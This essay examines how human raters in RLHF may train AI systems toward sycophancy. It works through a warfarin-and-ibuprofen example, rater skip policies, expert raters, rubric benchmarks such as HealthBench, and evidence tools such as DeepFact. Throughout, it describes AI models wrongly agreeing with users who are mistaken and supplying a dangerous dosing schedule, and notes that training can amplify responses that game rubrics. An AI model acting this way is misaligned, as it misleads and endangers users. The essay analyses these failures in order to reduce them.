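When half the raters know the answer, the rule changes the correction's narrow loss to a comfortable win. When a tenth know it, the wrong agreement wins whatever the instructions are. The side effect is speculative, but it would remove the correction's majority in the middle row and leave it worse off in the top row than with no rule. A developer would therefore do well to test a new instruction on items with known answers before relying on it.

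### Skipping a prompt

Instructions can also cover what a rater should do when she can't judge a response. OpenAI generally told its InstructGPT contractors to skip evaluations that required expertise they lacked. Contractors who rate responses from Google's assistant Gemini had a similar option until December 2024.

The contractors work for GlobalLogic, an outsourcing firm. According to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, the old guidelines told them to skip a task if they lacked critical expertise, for example in coding or maths. The new wording was "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Contractors were instead to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note that they didn't know the field. They could still skip a prompt if much of the information was missing, or if it contained harmful content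 that required a special consent form. TechCrunch first reported the change after seeing internal guidance.

Techzine's *Google's Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* gives the example of a niche cardiology question, which a contractor with no scientific background could previously have skipped. One contractor objected that skipping was meant to improve accuracy by giving the task to someone better.

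Google told Engadget that raters give useful feedback on style, format and other factors, not only content. It added that their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but, taken together, help it measure how well its systems work. A spokesperson argued that the new wording would not necessarily make Gemini less accurate, because contractors rate only the parts they understand.

This is a fair defence if Google keeps the scores separate. A contractor who can't assess advice on warfarin can still report that a response is badly laid out, and Google could use that score while ignoring her view of the medicine. But it is a poor defence if she also has to choose an overall winner. She can judge only the tone, the layout and whether the man gets his schedule, and the response that wrongly agrees with him probably does better on those. The result then depends largely on how Google uses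 the notes about missing knowledge, which its reply did not explain. Even if Google uses the ratings only for measurement, bad ratings could lead it to mistake a worse model for an improvement.

Skipping has a drawback too, because it removes the hardest prompts from the data. For the developer whose prompts are half everyday and half specialist, 90% of raters know the answer to an everyday prompt and 10% know the answer to a specialist one. If everyone who doesn't know the answer skips, specialist prompts fall from half of the ratings to a tenth. The remaining ratings are much better, but the reward model has few examples from medicine or law to learn from unless the developer sends the skipped prompts to experts.

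That calculation also assumes that raters know when they don't know the answer. Suppose that 100 raters see the warfarin pair. Ten know the answer and choose the correction 95% of the time. Another 30 find the man's theory convincing and always choose the agreeing response. The other 60 realise they don't know and guess evenly. If all 100 have to answer, the correction wins 39.5% of the votes. If the 60 skip, it wins only 24%, because the raters who were convinced by the theory now make up most of the voters. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the wrong response's lead in reward grows from about 0.43 to 1.17. Letting raters skip works well when the uninformed ones are unsure of themselves, but it can backfire when they are confident.

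### Ties and stated confidence

Marking a tie keeps doubtful raters in the data if the developer counts ties. If the 60 mark the pair as a tie and the developer counts each tie as half a vote for each response, the correction's share returns to 39.5%, with less random variation than if they guessed. If the developer discards ties, the effect is the same as if the raters had skipped the pair.

A tie can also mean different things. Apple's raters can mark two replies as "Same" when they are equally strong or equally weak, but a rater who can't tell which is right might also choose "Same". Yasunaga and colleagues handled this better by offering "I don't know" in their questions about correctness, separately from the option that neither response is better.

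This suggests amending the truth-first rule so that when a rater can't tell which response is truer, and the difference could matter to the user, she marks the pair as undecided instead of moving on to helpfulness. In the case of the man's dosing schedule, she would then reward neither the agreeing response nor the correction. The amendment would keep the AI from learning some bad lessons, but it wouldn't teach the AI to correct such mistakes.

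Asking raters how confident they are keeps more information. In the previous section's example, 10% of raters know the answer and the correction wins 41% of the votes. If the developer counted each uninformed rater's vote as a fifth of an informed rater's, the correction's share would rise to about 56%. Any weight below a third would give the correction a majority. Again, this works only if the uninformed raters report low confidence.

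Many rating forms record how much better one response is than the other, which developers shouldn't confuse with how confident the rater is. Apple's scale runs from "Slightly Better" to "Much Better", but a rater may be certain that one response is only slightly better. In the warfarin pair, one response must be much better than the other, but an honest untrained rater would say she doesn't know which.

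### When raters have to answer anyway

If a developer allows none of these options, some ratings will record opinions that nobody holds, which survey researchers call non-attitudes. In the 1960s the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people asked the same political question months apart gave essentially random answers. Ghafouri and colleagues apply this finding to AI training. They explain that people answer to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant, and that the distribution of answers changes dramatically when a survey offers "I don't know".

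They also distinguish non-attitudes from preferences that people construct on the spot from whatever stands out. The untrained rater may have both at once. She has no view on whether ibuprofen is safe with warfarin, but she can quickly decide which response seems better, and the form records only that preference.

Ghafouri and colleagues examined two existing datasets and found that inconsistency leaned in particular directions, so these ratings don't simply cancel out. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's judgement of harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. The choice of raters therefore matters a great deal, but these findings don't show that the remaining raters were right.

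The evidence also concerns values more than facts. The researchers accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better, and they worry most about contested matters such as harmfulness and political neutrality. But whether ibuprofen is safe with warfarin doesn't depend on what raters think. The researchers' main remedy is to check whether people give the same answer when asked again. That would catch a rater who guesses about warfarin, but not one who finds the man's theory convincing every time.

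*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested raters for what psychologists call choice blindness, the failure to notice that one's choice has been switched. Fifty people compared pairs of AI responses, chose the better one and then explained why. On a fifth of the trials, the explanation page secretly showed the response they had rejected as the one they had picked. Participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four of theirs.

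Some participants then defended the response they had rejected. One had picked a response that explained why people call Lucifer the morning star by connecting the name to the planet Venus. After the swap, the page showed a response that wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised its "specific and accurate information". Participants' justifications for undetected swaps were about as long as those for genuine choices and took about as long to write. Requiring raters to justify their choices in order to make them take truth seriously may therefore produce convincing reasons without much judgement behind them.

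The experiment doesn't show that the original choices were arbitrary. Some people may have forgotten which response was which, since the explanation page no longer showed the two side by side, but a rater who forgets a choice might still have made it for good reasons. Others may have noticed the swap and not bothered to object. Wu found some sign of awareness in 40% of participants. The study is also small and is a preprint.

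Another experiment by Wu, in which he trained reward models on preference pairs with some labels reversed, bears more directly on the harm from forced answers. Reversing 30% of the labels nearly destroyed what the models learned when he chose the closest pairs, meaning those whose two responses got similar scores from a reward model, but did little damage when he chose the clearest ones. Ordinary accuracy checks may not reveal such damage, since accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points when 10% of labels were reversed at random. So developers should worry most about forced answers on close pairs. The warfarin pair might not be one of these if the dosing schedule gives the agreeing response a clear lead.

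### Telling raters to check

The remaining option is to have raters look up what they don't know. Apple nearly requires this by telling raters not to count a claim as truthful if they can't verify it through a search or common sources. This instruction is much more useful to the untrained rater than being told to put truth first. She has to look for support instead of rating the two responses equally truthful because both sound plausible. A search for the two drugs together would probably turn up the warning within a minute or two.

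Google asked for less checking in 2023, when its contractors were rating Bard, Gemini's predecessor. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* reports that some guidelines told them to rely on their current knowledge or a quick web search, and included the line "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check." One training example asked them to judge Bard's dosage recommendations for lisinopril, a blood pressure drug. A quick search might have been enough to check a standard dose, but it would be less likely to reveal an exception for a patient with kidney disease.

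A requirement to check works only if raters have time to follow it. Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*, which draws on the Guardian's interviews with Google's raters, reports that GlobalLogic paid its American raters $16 to $21 an hour and that many faced tight deadlines and rapidly changing guidelines. A rater who loses money or misses a target by looking up warfarin has a reason to skip it, so a developer who wants her to check has to pay for the time it takes.

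## Second view: pay people who know the answer

A pharmacist would probably see at once what is wrong with the man's theory about ibuprofen. If untrained raters choose the response that wrongly agrees with him because they don't know about the interaction, the most direct remedy is to hire raters who do.

In the earlier voting example, raters who know about the interaction pick the correction 95% of the time. If every rater were a pharmacist, a majority of three would pick it more than 99% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the 95% rate would give the correction a lead of about 2.9 in reward. Pharmacists would also favour the agreeing response for the woman who prefers paracetamol, so the assistant would learn to correct the man without learning to argue with her.

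A developer wouldn't have to replace everyone. Take a specialist prompt on which 10% of ordinary raters know the answer and the correction wins 41% of their votes, as in that example. If experts cast a share e of all the votes, the correction's share is

0.95e + 0.41(1 − e)

This equals one half when e is one sixth. Above that, training favours the correction over the wrong agreement, but only weakly while the majority is small. The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that experts are right 95% of the time.

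### Finding, matching and paying experts

A developer first has to decide who counts as an expert. Yasunaga and colleagues hired experts through Surge AI, which supplies people to label data, and paid them $250 an hour. They recruited separately for general prompts, mathematics and each of 30 college subjects, so that an accountant, for example, would not judge biology answers.

Their results suggest that paid experts can catch flaws that a check of the final answer would miss. For the college subjects and mathematics, the researchers already had the correct final answers and could pick out the responses that reached them. Experts then read the reasoning in those responses, and the researchers discarded about 40% of the examples because the experts found flaws in it. Some of these might have left a user with the right conclusion and a false explanation.

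Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, matched people to material even more closely to test how well specialists can check long AI-written research reports. They recruited PhD students in fields such as public health and control theory who had each published as a first author and reviewed papers in the area. Each student wrote six research questions about their own specialism, AI systems answered them with reports, and the student chose the three reports they felt most confident about checking. The researchers wanted current students because, in pilot work, more senior researchers had often been less attentive to fine detail. They paid about $30 an hour on average, and the students had to pass hidden test items to receive the full amount.

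Both projects hired people who knew their subjects, but one paid about eight times as much as the other. The total cost depends heavily on the kind of expert a developer wants. If a comparison takes five minutes, three experts at $250 an hour would cost $62.50 per preference pair, or $6.25 million for 100,000 pairs. One ordinary rater at $20 an hour would cost about $167,000 for the same number. A large AI company could afford the experts, but it might struggle to find enough of them with time to spare.

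Physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 example responses for OpenAI, according to its *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT*. If each review took five minutes, that would be about 58,000 hours, or roughly 30 years of full-time work for one person. The physicians point out problems such as missing context or a response that sounds too confident. OpenAI describes their feedback as a way to measure its models, which is different from training a reward model on preference pairs.

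Developers can also save experts' time by choosing what to show them. Huang and colleagues took 40 claims from each report, favouring those central to its argument and those that an automatic checker flagged as doubtful. A developer could select preference pairs in a similar way, but would miss any false claim that the checker did not flag.

Using AI models as the experts would be cheaper still. Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, gave models 1,000 items from finance, law and biomedicine that human experts had already labelled. The best conventional model matched the experts' labels 69% of the time on average, and models with extended reasoning did only slightly better. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so these figures are a poor guide to current ones. But developers still need labels from human experts to measure how much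 newer models have improved.

### Writing the knowledge down once

An expert who compares two responses produces one label for one pair. If she instead writes a rubric, a list of criteria for marking responses to a prompt, the developer can use it on any number of responses to that prompt. Reinforcement learning often generates many responses to the same prompt, so this could save a lot of time. A rubric that took an hour to write, at $250 an hour, would cost 25 cents per response if the developer used it on 1,000 responses, plus the cost of applying it.

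OpenAI's HealthBench, released in May 2025, applies this idea to medicine. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. It contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria for grading responses. The physicians wrote criteria specific to each conversation, such as facts a response should include or jargon it should avoid, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025). Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. A language model, GPT-4.1, checks which criteria each response meets.

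An invented rubric for the man on warfarin might look like this:

| Criterion | Points | Agreeing response | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding | +10 | Not met | Met |
| Advises him to ask a doctor or pharmacist first | +6 | Not met | Met |
| Gives a schedule for taking ibuprofen | −10 | Met | Not met |
| Uses plain language | +3 | Met | Met |
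| **Total** | | **−7** | **19** |

The grader can apply this rubric without knowing pharmacology, because it only has to check whether a response contains a warning or a schedule. A rubric for the woman would award points for confirming that paracetamol is the better choice, so it would reward agreement when the user is right.

It is less clear how much HealthBench rewards correcting a user. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* lists the benchmark's five scoring categories as communication quality, instruction-following, accuracy, contextual understanding and completeness, and none is specifically about false beliefs. A physician could reward a correction under accuracy, or deduct points for endorsing the man's theory. But a criterion that only requires a warning would also reward a response that tells him he is right about clotting and then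 mentions bleeding in its last line. A developer worried about sycophancy should probably ask for a separate criterion on whether the response identifies the user's mistake.

OpenAI released a successor, HealthBench Professional, in April 2026. According to the paper's abstract, at least three physicians write and review each rubric over three phases, which should catch some of the omissions a single author would make. The successor covers tasks that clinicians bring to ChatGPT. The original also includes conversations with lay people, so it is closer to the case of a patient with a mistaken theory about his medicine.

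The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.4 beat physicians on the company's own new benchmark, even when the physicians had unlimited time and internet access. If the claim holds up, physicians could still be useful judges, because noticing a missing warning is usually easier than writing a complete answer. But one physician's quick verdict would be a weaker check on a model that usually writes better answers than she does.

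A response can also meet every criterion in a physician's rubric and still contain an error that the physician did not foresee. Because training rewards whatever scores well, it might make such responses more common, much as it did when Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for passing two simple tests.

### How often experts and crowdworkers choose differently

Hiring experts is worth the money only if they choose differently from the people they replace. MultiPref, a public dataset of 10,461 comparisons between AI responses, allows a direct test because two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged every pair. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) reanalyses this dataset.

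Each group had only two people, so many comparisons have no majority. Jha therefore focused on the 2,885 pairs where the crowdworkers agreed with each other and the experts did too. The two groups gave different labels to 23.6% of these pairs. They picked opposite winners on 9.2%, or about 265 pairs. In the other disagreements, one group picked a winner and the other called a tie.

The 9.2% figure could be too high or too low as an estimate of what expertise changes. Jha calls it a floor, because pairs on which everyone in a group agrees are probably easier than average. But some of the reversals may have nothing to do with expertise. Across the whole dataset, the two experts disagreed on 50.1% of pairs, so a second pair of experts might also have contradicted the first pair fairly often. MultiPref has only two experts per comparison, so nobody can check this with its data.

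The analysis is also a preprint by a single author, and it measures preference, not correctness, so when the groups name opposite winners, the data don't show which group was right. An expert would presumably prefer the correction in the warfarin pair because it is true, but an expert's choice between two drafts of a wedding speech might reflect only taste. Jha's results suggest that the choice of raters changes a noticeable share of labels, but they don't establish that the experts' labels are more truthful.

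Averaging can hide these differences. Jha ranked the six models in MultiPref by each group's votes and got the same order both times. But he estimates that with ten models, changing the raters would change the ranking 86% of the time. A reward model learns from individual pairs, so even a stable ranking is little assurance that the training data is sound.

Jha also had three AI models judge a sample of the pairs, showing each pair in both orders. All three agreed with the crowd more often than with the experts. The gap was 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points on pairs where a judge gave the same verdict in both orders. It shrank to between 2.2 and 4.3 points in the main analysis, which Jha had chosen in advance and which included all the pairs, and for two of the judges the margin of error reached zero. Swapping the order of the responses had a much larger effect, reversing the judges' verdicts on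 24 to 45% of pairs.

These models may lean this way because developers trained them on crowdworkers' preferences, a possibility Jha mentions but could not test. If so, replacing experts with an AI judge may partly bring back the crowd's judgement. Expert-written rubrics should reduce this risk, because the AI only has to decide whether a response contains a particular warning, not which response is better.

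### When specialists checked claims in their own fields

*DeepFact* tests the assumption behind hiring experts more directly by measuring how often specialists are right. The PhD students judged whether the published literature supported individual sentences in the reports they had chosen. The researchers already knew the correct answers for a quarter of the sentences, which they had hidden among the rest.

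Huang and colleagues made the false items by adding errors to genuine sentences. In one, they changed "about one" antibiotic-resistance gene per 1,000 bacterial cells to one per 300. In another, they swapped the findings of two papers. For the true items, they picked narrow claims with a citation and confirmed that the source supported them. They made four false items for every true one.

Working alone, the specialists judged 60.8% of the hidden items correctly, even though they were generally confident in their answers. The researchers then introduced a procedure they call Audit-then-Score, which works as follows:

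1. An AI agent searches the literature, judges the same claims and explains each verdict.
2. Where its verdict differs from the current label, a specialist compares its evidence with the existing explanation.
3. The specialist keeps or changes the label, and the result becomes the starting point for the next round.

The specialists went through three rounds of this, each with a stronger agent. The researchers warned them that the agents made mistakes, but did not say how good each agent was. Accuracy on the hidden items rose to 80.4%, then 85.3%, then 90.9%. The paper's summary attributes the rise to four rounds, including an initial one in which the specialists worked alone.

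These percentages are hard to interpret because most of the test items were false. The final test set had 143 hidden items, 120 false and 23 true. The reported figures correspond to 87 correct answers at the start and 130 at the end, so accuracy appears to be the unweighted share of items judged correctly. Someone who marked every claim as unsupported would have scored 84%, far better than the specialists did alone. The specialists weren't trying to exploit this imbalance, so their judgement isn't worthless, but 50% is the wrong benchmark for their score.

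The paper doesn't give separate results for true and false items, but we can work out a range from the totals. The specialists made 56 mistakes at the start, and at most 23 of those could have been on true items, so they accepted between 33 and 56 of the 120 false claims (28% to 47%). Accepting a plausible false claim leads a rater to reward an AI for agreeing with a user who is wrong, and these specialists often made that mistake in their own fields.

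Growing suspicion can't fully explain the later improvement, though it might explain part of it, since marking more claims as unsupported would raise the score on this test. By the end the specialists had caught at least 107 of the 120 false items (89%), while the finished benchmark labels only 27% of the other claims unsupported. Specialists who had become suspicious of everything would have rejected far more of those other claims.

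Huang and colleagues also report how the specialists responded to the agent. Their percentages match the first audit round and convert into these counts:

| Before the audit | Items | Specialist correct after the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 64 |
| Only the agent right | 40 | 32 |
| Only the specialist right | 23 | 19 |
| Both wrong | 16 | 0 |

The specialists accepted most of the agent's good corrections and resisted most of its bad ones. Together they reached 80.4%, compared with about 73% for the agent and 60.8% for the specialists alone. When both started out wrong, the audit never corrected the error, partly because an audit begins only when the two disagree.

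The first round of checking took 65.5% of the specialists' total effort. The three audit rounds together took 34.5%, as the number of claims that needed attention fell from 621 to 182. The researchers also estimated that final accuracy would have dropped only to 89.5% if the specialists had audited a random three quarters of the disputes in each round.

*DeepFact* doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the agents' evidence, because no group of specialists took a second look without an agent, and that alone might have raised accuracy. The experiment also had no group of non-experts, so it can't show whether specialists did better than crowdworkers would have, with or without the same help. The comparison with crowdworkers matters for the third view, which would give non-experts the means to judge.

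Defenders of hiring experts can fairly object that this was an exceptionally hard test. A single claim in such a report can take hours to check, and the researchers had made the errors easy to miss. The interaction between warfarin and ibuprofen, by contrast, is standard knowledge for a pharmacist, and a figure near 95% may well be realistic for questions like that. Many of users' false beliefs are probably closer to the warfarin case than to a swapped citation in soil science. But a developer who pays for experts may assume they are always about that reliable and stop checking them with known-answer items.

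### Narrow expertise

Expertise can be narrower than a job title suggests. In a pilot, Huang and colleagues asked researchers who train language models by reinforcement learning to check reports about models that look up documents, and asked researchers who work on those models to check reports about reinforcement learning. Both groups worked on language models, but they were often slower and made more errors outside their own specialism. A developer who sends medical prompts to any doctor, regardless of specialty, may have the same problem without noticing it.

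The evidence from medicine is less clear. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) found no difference in how much physicians agreed with each other when they judged cases within their own specialty. But the researchers had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases OpenAI had assigned, and they accept that their test could have missed a real effect. Because they measured agreement, even a precise result wouldn't have shown whether physicians are more often right within their specialty.

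Some prompts require several kinds of knowledge. Suppose the man on warfarin hurt his back at work and also asks whether he can claim compensation and when he can safely lift things again. A pharmacist could judge the advice about ibuprofen, but probably not the advice about compensation or lifting. If an expert is right 95% of the time in her own field and 60% of the time outside it, she would judge all three parts correctly only about 34% of the time. Three experts who each judged the part they knew would all be right about 86% of the time.

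Splitting the work like this fits Coyne's proposal to use different raters for different qualities, but it brings back the problem of how to combine their scores. If a response gives excellent legal advice and a dangerous dosing schedule, a simple average could hide the danger. The developer would need a rule that lets a serious error outweigh good advice elsewhere, and HealthBench's negative points are one way to do that.

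### Errors that a whole field shares

Experts can also share the same mistakes. If a profession's accepted answer is wrong on 5% of questions, asking more of its members won't correct those mistakes, because they all learned the same answers. On those questions, a user who disagrees with the profession may be right, and expert raters would then train the assistant to disagree with a user who is correct.

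Expert labels can also go out of date. Huang and colleagues give an example from SciFact, a set of scientific claims that people have labelled as supported or refuted. One claim labelled as true is that medicines for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder do not raise the risk of serious cardiovascular events. This fits earlier research, but more recent studies with longer follow-up report a modest increase in cardiovascular disease. The newer studies cover a broader set of conditions, so they don't flatly contradict the earlier results, but an AI should not confidently correct a user who mentions them.

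Agreement between experts may not reveal these problems. In the pilot for *DeepFact*, a second rater whose field was slightly different often deferred to the first. This made their labels agree without making them more accurate. Such agreement would also mislead methods that infer a rater's reliability from patterns of agreement.

Asking experts for evidence as well as a verdict would help with some of this. A stored explanation shows which studies a label rests on, so someone can challenge the label when newer studies appear, as the audit procedure allows. This helps less when the whole literature shares the mistake. Even then, an expert who follows the best available evidence seems a better guide than a rater who has none and can't tell which questions the profession got wrong.

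### Questions on which experts divide

Physicians often disagree about whether a response is good enough. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 judgements in which 186 physicians decided whether AI responses met particular HealthBench criteria. The physicians split on 22.5% of cases. They marked criteria as met 77% of the time. Two people who did that at random would split on about 35% of cases, so the physicians agreed more often than chance, but not by a very large margin.

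As a grader, GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 against the physicians' judgements on a measure that gives equal weight to criteria met and not met, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Physicians compared with each other scored between 0.57 and 0.73, depending on the theme of the conversation. The model therefore agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed among themselves, and no grader could match all of them when they contradict one another.

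More careful hiring would probably not remove much of the disagreement. Differences in strictness between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in their judgements. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the rate of disagreement by 0.06 percentage points. Most of the variation depended on the particular case, and the researchers could not explain most of it.

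In a separate group process, physicians had sorted some of the prompts by the kind of uncertainty involved. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the prompt was ambiguous or left out information, 13.4% where medicine had no settled answer, and 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. Apparently, physicians can agree on how to answer an unsettled question. Giving them fuller prompts might therefore reduce disagreement, although this factor explained only about 3% of the variation.

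The man on warfarin also leaves out a lot, including his age and whether he has ever had a stomach ulcer. One physician might want the assistant to ask about these before giving advice, and another might want an immediate warning. They could mark many details of the correction differently and still both reject the dosing schedule, so experts can disagree about the quality of an answer while agreeing that the user is wrong.

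In other cases the experts really disagree about the facts. Borgohain and Mariathas cite research in which agreement among pathologists reading breast biopsies fell to 48% for atypia, a borderline diagnosis. In another study they cite, pathologists who looked at the same atypia case a second time repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. Paying for more pathologists would give a better estimate of how opinion divides, but might not produce an answer that a developer should treat as correct.

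Preference pairs don't record why raters disagree, so a 60–40 split gives the same lead in reward whether experts are weighing balanced evidence or untrained raters have fallen for the man's theory. A developer who kept the experts' reasons could tell these cases apart. When experts are divided on the evidence, a user who takes the minority view hasn't made a false claim, and the developer should reward the response that explains the disagreement to him.

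## Third view: give non-experts the means to judge

The specialists in *DeepFact* judged many more claims correctly once an AI agent had shown them evidence. An untrained rater might benefit from similar help. She could choose between the two responses to the man on warfarin without learning pharmacology, as long as she had some other reliable sign of which one is right. If that works, a developer could keep its ordinary raters and spend the money on tools.

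### How a novice can choose between experts

Philosophers have worked on a very similar problem. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can choose between two experts who contradict each other when she has no opinion of her own that she trusts on their subject. He argues that she can have grounds for thinking one expert's reasons are better than the other's, even though she may not know what those reasons are. He is disagreeing with another philosopher, John Hardwig, who had described a layperson's reliance on experts as blind.

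Goldman separates esoteric statements, which a novice can't check for herself, from exoteric ones, which she can. An untrained rater can't check that ibuprofen impairs platelets, but she can read the leaflet packed with warfarin and see that it warns about ibuprofen. A statement can also change from esoteric to exoteric. A novice can't check a prediction of an eclipse years away, but on the predicted day anyone in the right town can look up and see whether it happens.

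He then lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use. A rater who compares two anonymous responses has very little of it:

| Goldman's evidence | What the rater has | What a developer could add |
|---|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | Two arguments that don't answer each other | A debate |
| Agreement from other experts | Nothing | Answers from other models or people |
| Credentials, or ratings by other experts | Nothing | Little, if one model wrote both responses |
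| Interests and biases | Perhaps a suspicion that assistants flatter people | Figures on how often the model wrongly agrees |
| Track record | Nothing | The model's results on known-answer items |

If one expert rebuts every point and the other never manages a rebuttal, Goldman takes this as a fallible sign that the first knows more. The rater can't use this sign, because the two responses about ibuprofen are addressed to the man and neither rebuts the other. She can still compare how assured they sound, but Goldman considers this a poor guide. He cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who points out that demeanour is especially untrustworthy where people pay well for it. RLHF arguably creates a similar incentive, since developers reward whatever manner raters prefer.

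Asking for more opinions helps only if they are partly independent. Suppose advisers X and Y both assert a claim H. Goldman shows that the odds on H should then change by this factor:

[P(X asserts H | H true) / P(X asserts H | H false)] × [P(Y asserts H | X does, H true) / P(Y asserts H | X does, H false)]

If Y is just as likely to follow X when H is false as when H is true, the second fraction equals 1 and Y adds no evidence. Goldman's example is a guru whose followers repeat whatever he believes. Ten responses from the same assistant may be like ten followers, because a myth it learned in training will turn up in most of the responses. Another company's model would give a better second opinion, though it probably learned from much of the same text.

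### What disagreement tells a rater

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence a novice can get. Raters can't use a model's overall record to choose between two of its responses, but a developer can measure how often the model disagrees with users who are wrong and with users who are right.

Suppose known-answer items show that a model disagrees with 60% of wrong users and 5% of right ones. Disagreement is then 12 times as likely when the user is wrong. If 30% of users who make this kind of claim are wrong, a rater can estimate the probability that a particular user is wrong without assessing the pharmacology. The odds start at 3 to 7. If the model disagrees with the user, they rise to 36 to 7, a probability of about 84%. If it agrees, the probability falls to about 15%.

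A preference pair in which one response agrees and the other disagrees is weaker evidence that the user is wrong. If the model wrote the two responses independently, such a split would occur for 48% of wrong users and 9.5% of right ones, and would raise the probability that the user is wrong from 30% to about 68%. But responses to the same prompt aren't independent, so a developer would have to measure how often splits occur.

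The cue weakens once raters act on it. If they favour whichever response disagrees, training rewards disagreeing with users whether they are right or wrong. Suppose the model comes to disagree with 90% of wrong users and 60% of right ones. A single disagreement then raises the probability that the user is wrong only from 30% to 39%. A split pair, where only one response disagrees, lowers it from 30% to about 14%, because the model splits more often when the user is right. A rater who still favoured the disagreeing response in a split pair would usually pick the wrong one.

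This repeats the bonus for disagreeing, except that the raters now award it themselves. A developer could still use the cue to choose which prompts to send to an expert, as long as it isn't also used to choose the winning response.

### Sources and search

A rater can either judge the advisers, as Goldman suggests, or try to judge the issue herself. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later reply to Goldman, calls the second approach extremely unpromising because experts' training gives them such an advantage. Good sources reduce that advantage by replacing some statements that only experts can assess with ones she can check.

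*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) tested which kinds of help make raters more accurate. The raters judged single sentences from Gemini's responses and could all search the web. An AI checker broke each sentence into claims, searched for evidence, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. The researchers ran the checker 50 times on each sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of runs that agreed with it as the checker's confidence.

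Across 1,918 sentences, the checker was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual raters. But on the 280 sentences where the checker was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of raters. The researchers then showed different groups of raters different parts of the checker's output and compared the groups' accuracy on these 280 sentences.

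Only one combination, search results with selected quotations, made raters significantly more accurate overall, at 73.3% compared with 69.3% without help. When the checker's verdict was right, these raters scored 79.3%, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters. When it was wrong, they scored 64.0% compared with 61.5%, a difference that could be chance. Raters who also saw the checker's reasoning and verdict did even better when it was right, at 84 to 86%, but significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. They relied too much on the checker, accepting conclusions they might have rejected on their own.

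This suggests developers should show raters the quotations and hide the verdict. But the benefit may not last. In a later round, unaided raters from the same pool scored 82.7% on the full set, and the quotations no longer helped. Showing raters the checker's full output, including its verdict and confidence, now made them less accurate overall. Jain and colleagues attribute the change to practice, although better raters may also have been more likely to stay in the pool.

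Raters could probably judge the warfarin pair from quotations if the tool searched for the right evidence. This checker tested one sentence at a time, and most sentences in the agreeing response could pass. Ibuprofen does act on inflammation, and the schedule may match the one on the packet, but it is a mistake to apply that schedule to a man on warfarin. To catch wrong agreement, a tool should therefore also identify the user's own claim and look for evidence against it.

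More time to search doesn't guarantee better judgement. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each about surgery, contract law, the law of evidence and Lojban, a constructed language. For each question, participants read GPT-4's answer and its argument, knowing that it was usually but not always right, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions and the participants on 74%, so they would have done about as well by accepting every answer. The half who also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to look up scored 73%.

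Participants also became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues connect this with confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits existing beliefs. A rater who has just read the agreeing response might search for "ibuprofen inflammation", find that ibuprofen is an anti-inflammatory and feel reassured. However, the warfarin question is easier than the study's questions, because the researchers wrote or reworded those so that pasting them into a search engine would not turn up the answers.

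Careful research is also expensive. These participants earned $17.50 per question, while five minutes of an expert's time at $250 an hour costs about $21. The third view therefore saves little money on questions that take a non-expert 20 minutes. It is more attractive when a minute's search is enough, or when the developer can't find an expert at any price.

### Written critiques

A developer can have a model point out faults in a response so that the rater doesn't have to find them unaided. In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to write critiques of summaries, to help people notice flaws. In 2024, OpenAI introduced CriticGPT, which applied the idea to computer code. According to Jain and colleagues, CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

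A useful critique of the agreeing response would include the fact that the response leaves out the effect of ibuprofen on a man who takes warfarin, and would quote the warning in the leaflet. The rater could check both. A critique that objected only to "inadequate consideration of pharmacodynamic risk" would give her another expert-sounding opinion she couldn't assess.

Critics can also invent faults. Jain and colleagues mention a trade-off in the CriticGPT research, where a critic that reports more of the real faults also tends to report more imaginary ones. Suppose 30% of users are wrong, and a critic objects to 80% of wrong agreements and 20% of justified ones. An objection then raises the probability that the user is wrong from 30% to about 63%. If the developer makes the critic more thorough, and it objects to 95% of wrong agreements and 50% of justified ones, an objection raises the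 probability only to about 45%. The woman who rightly prefers paracetamol would then often get a response that talks her out of it.

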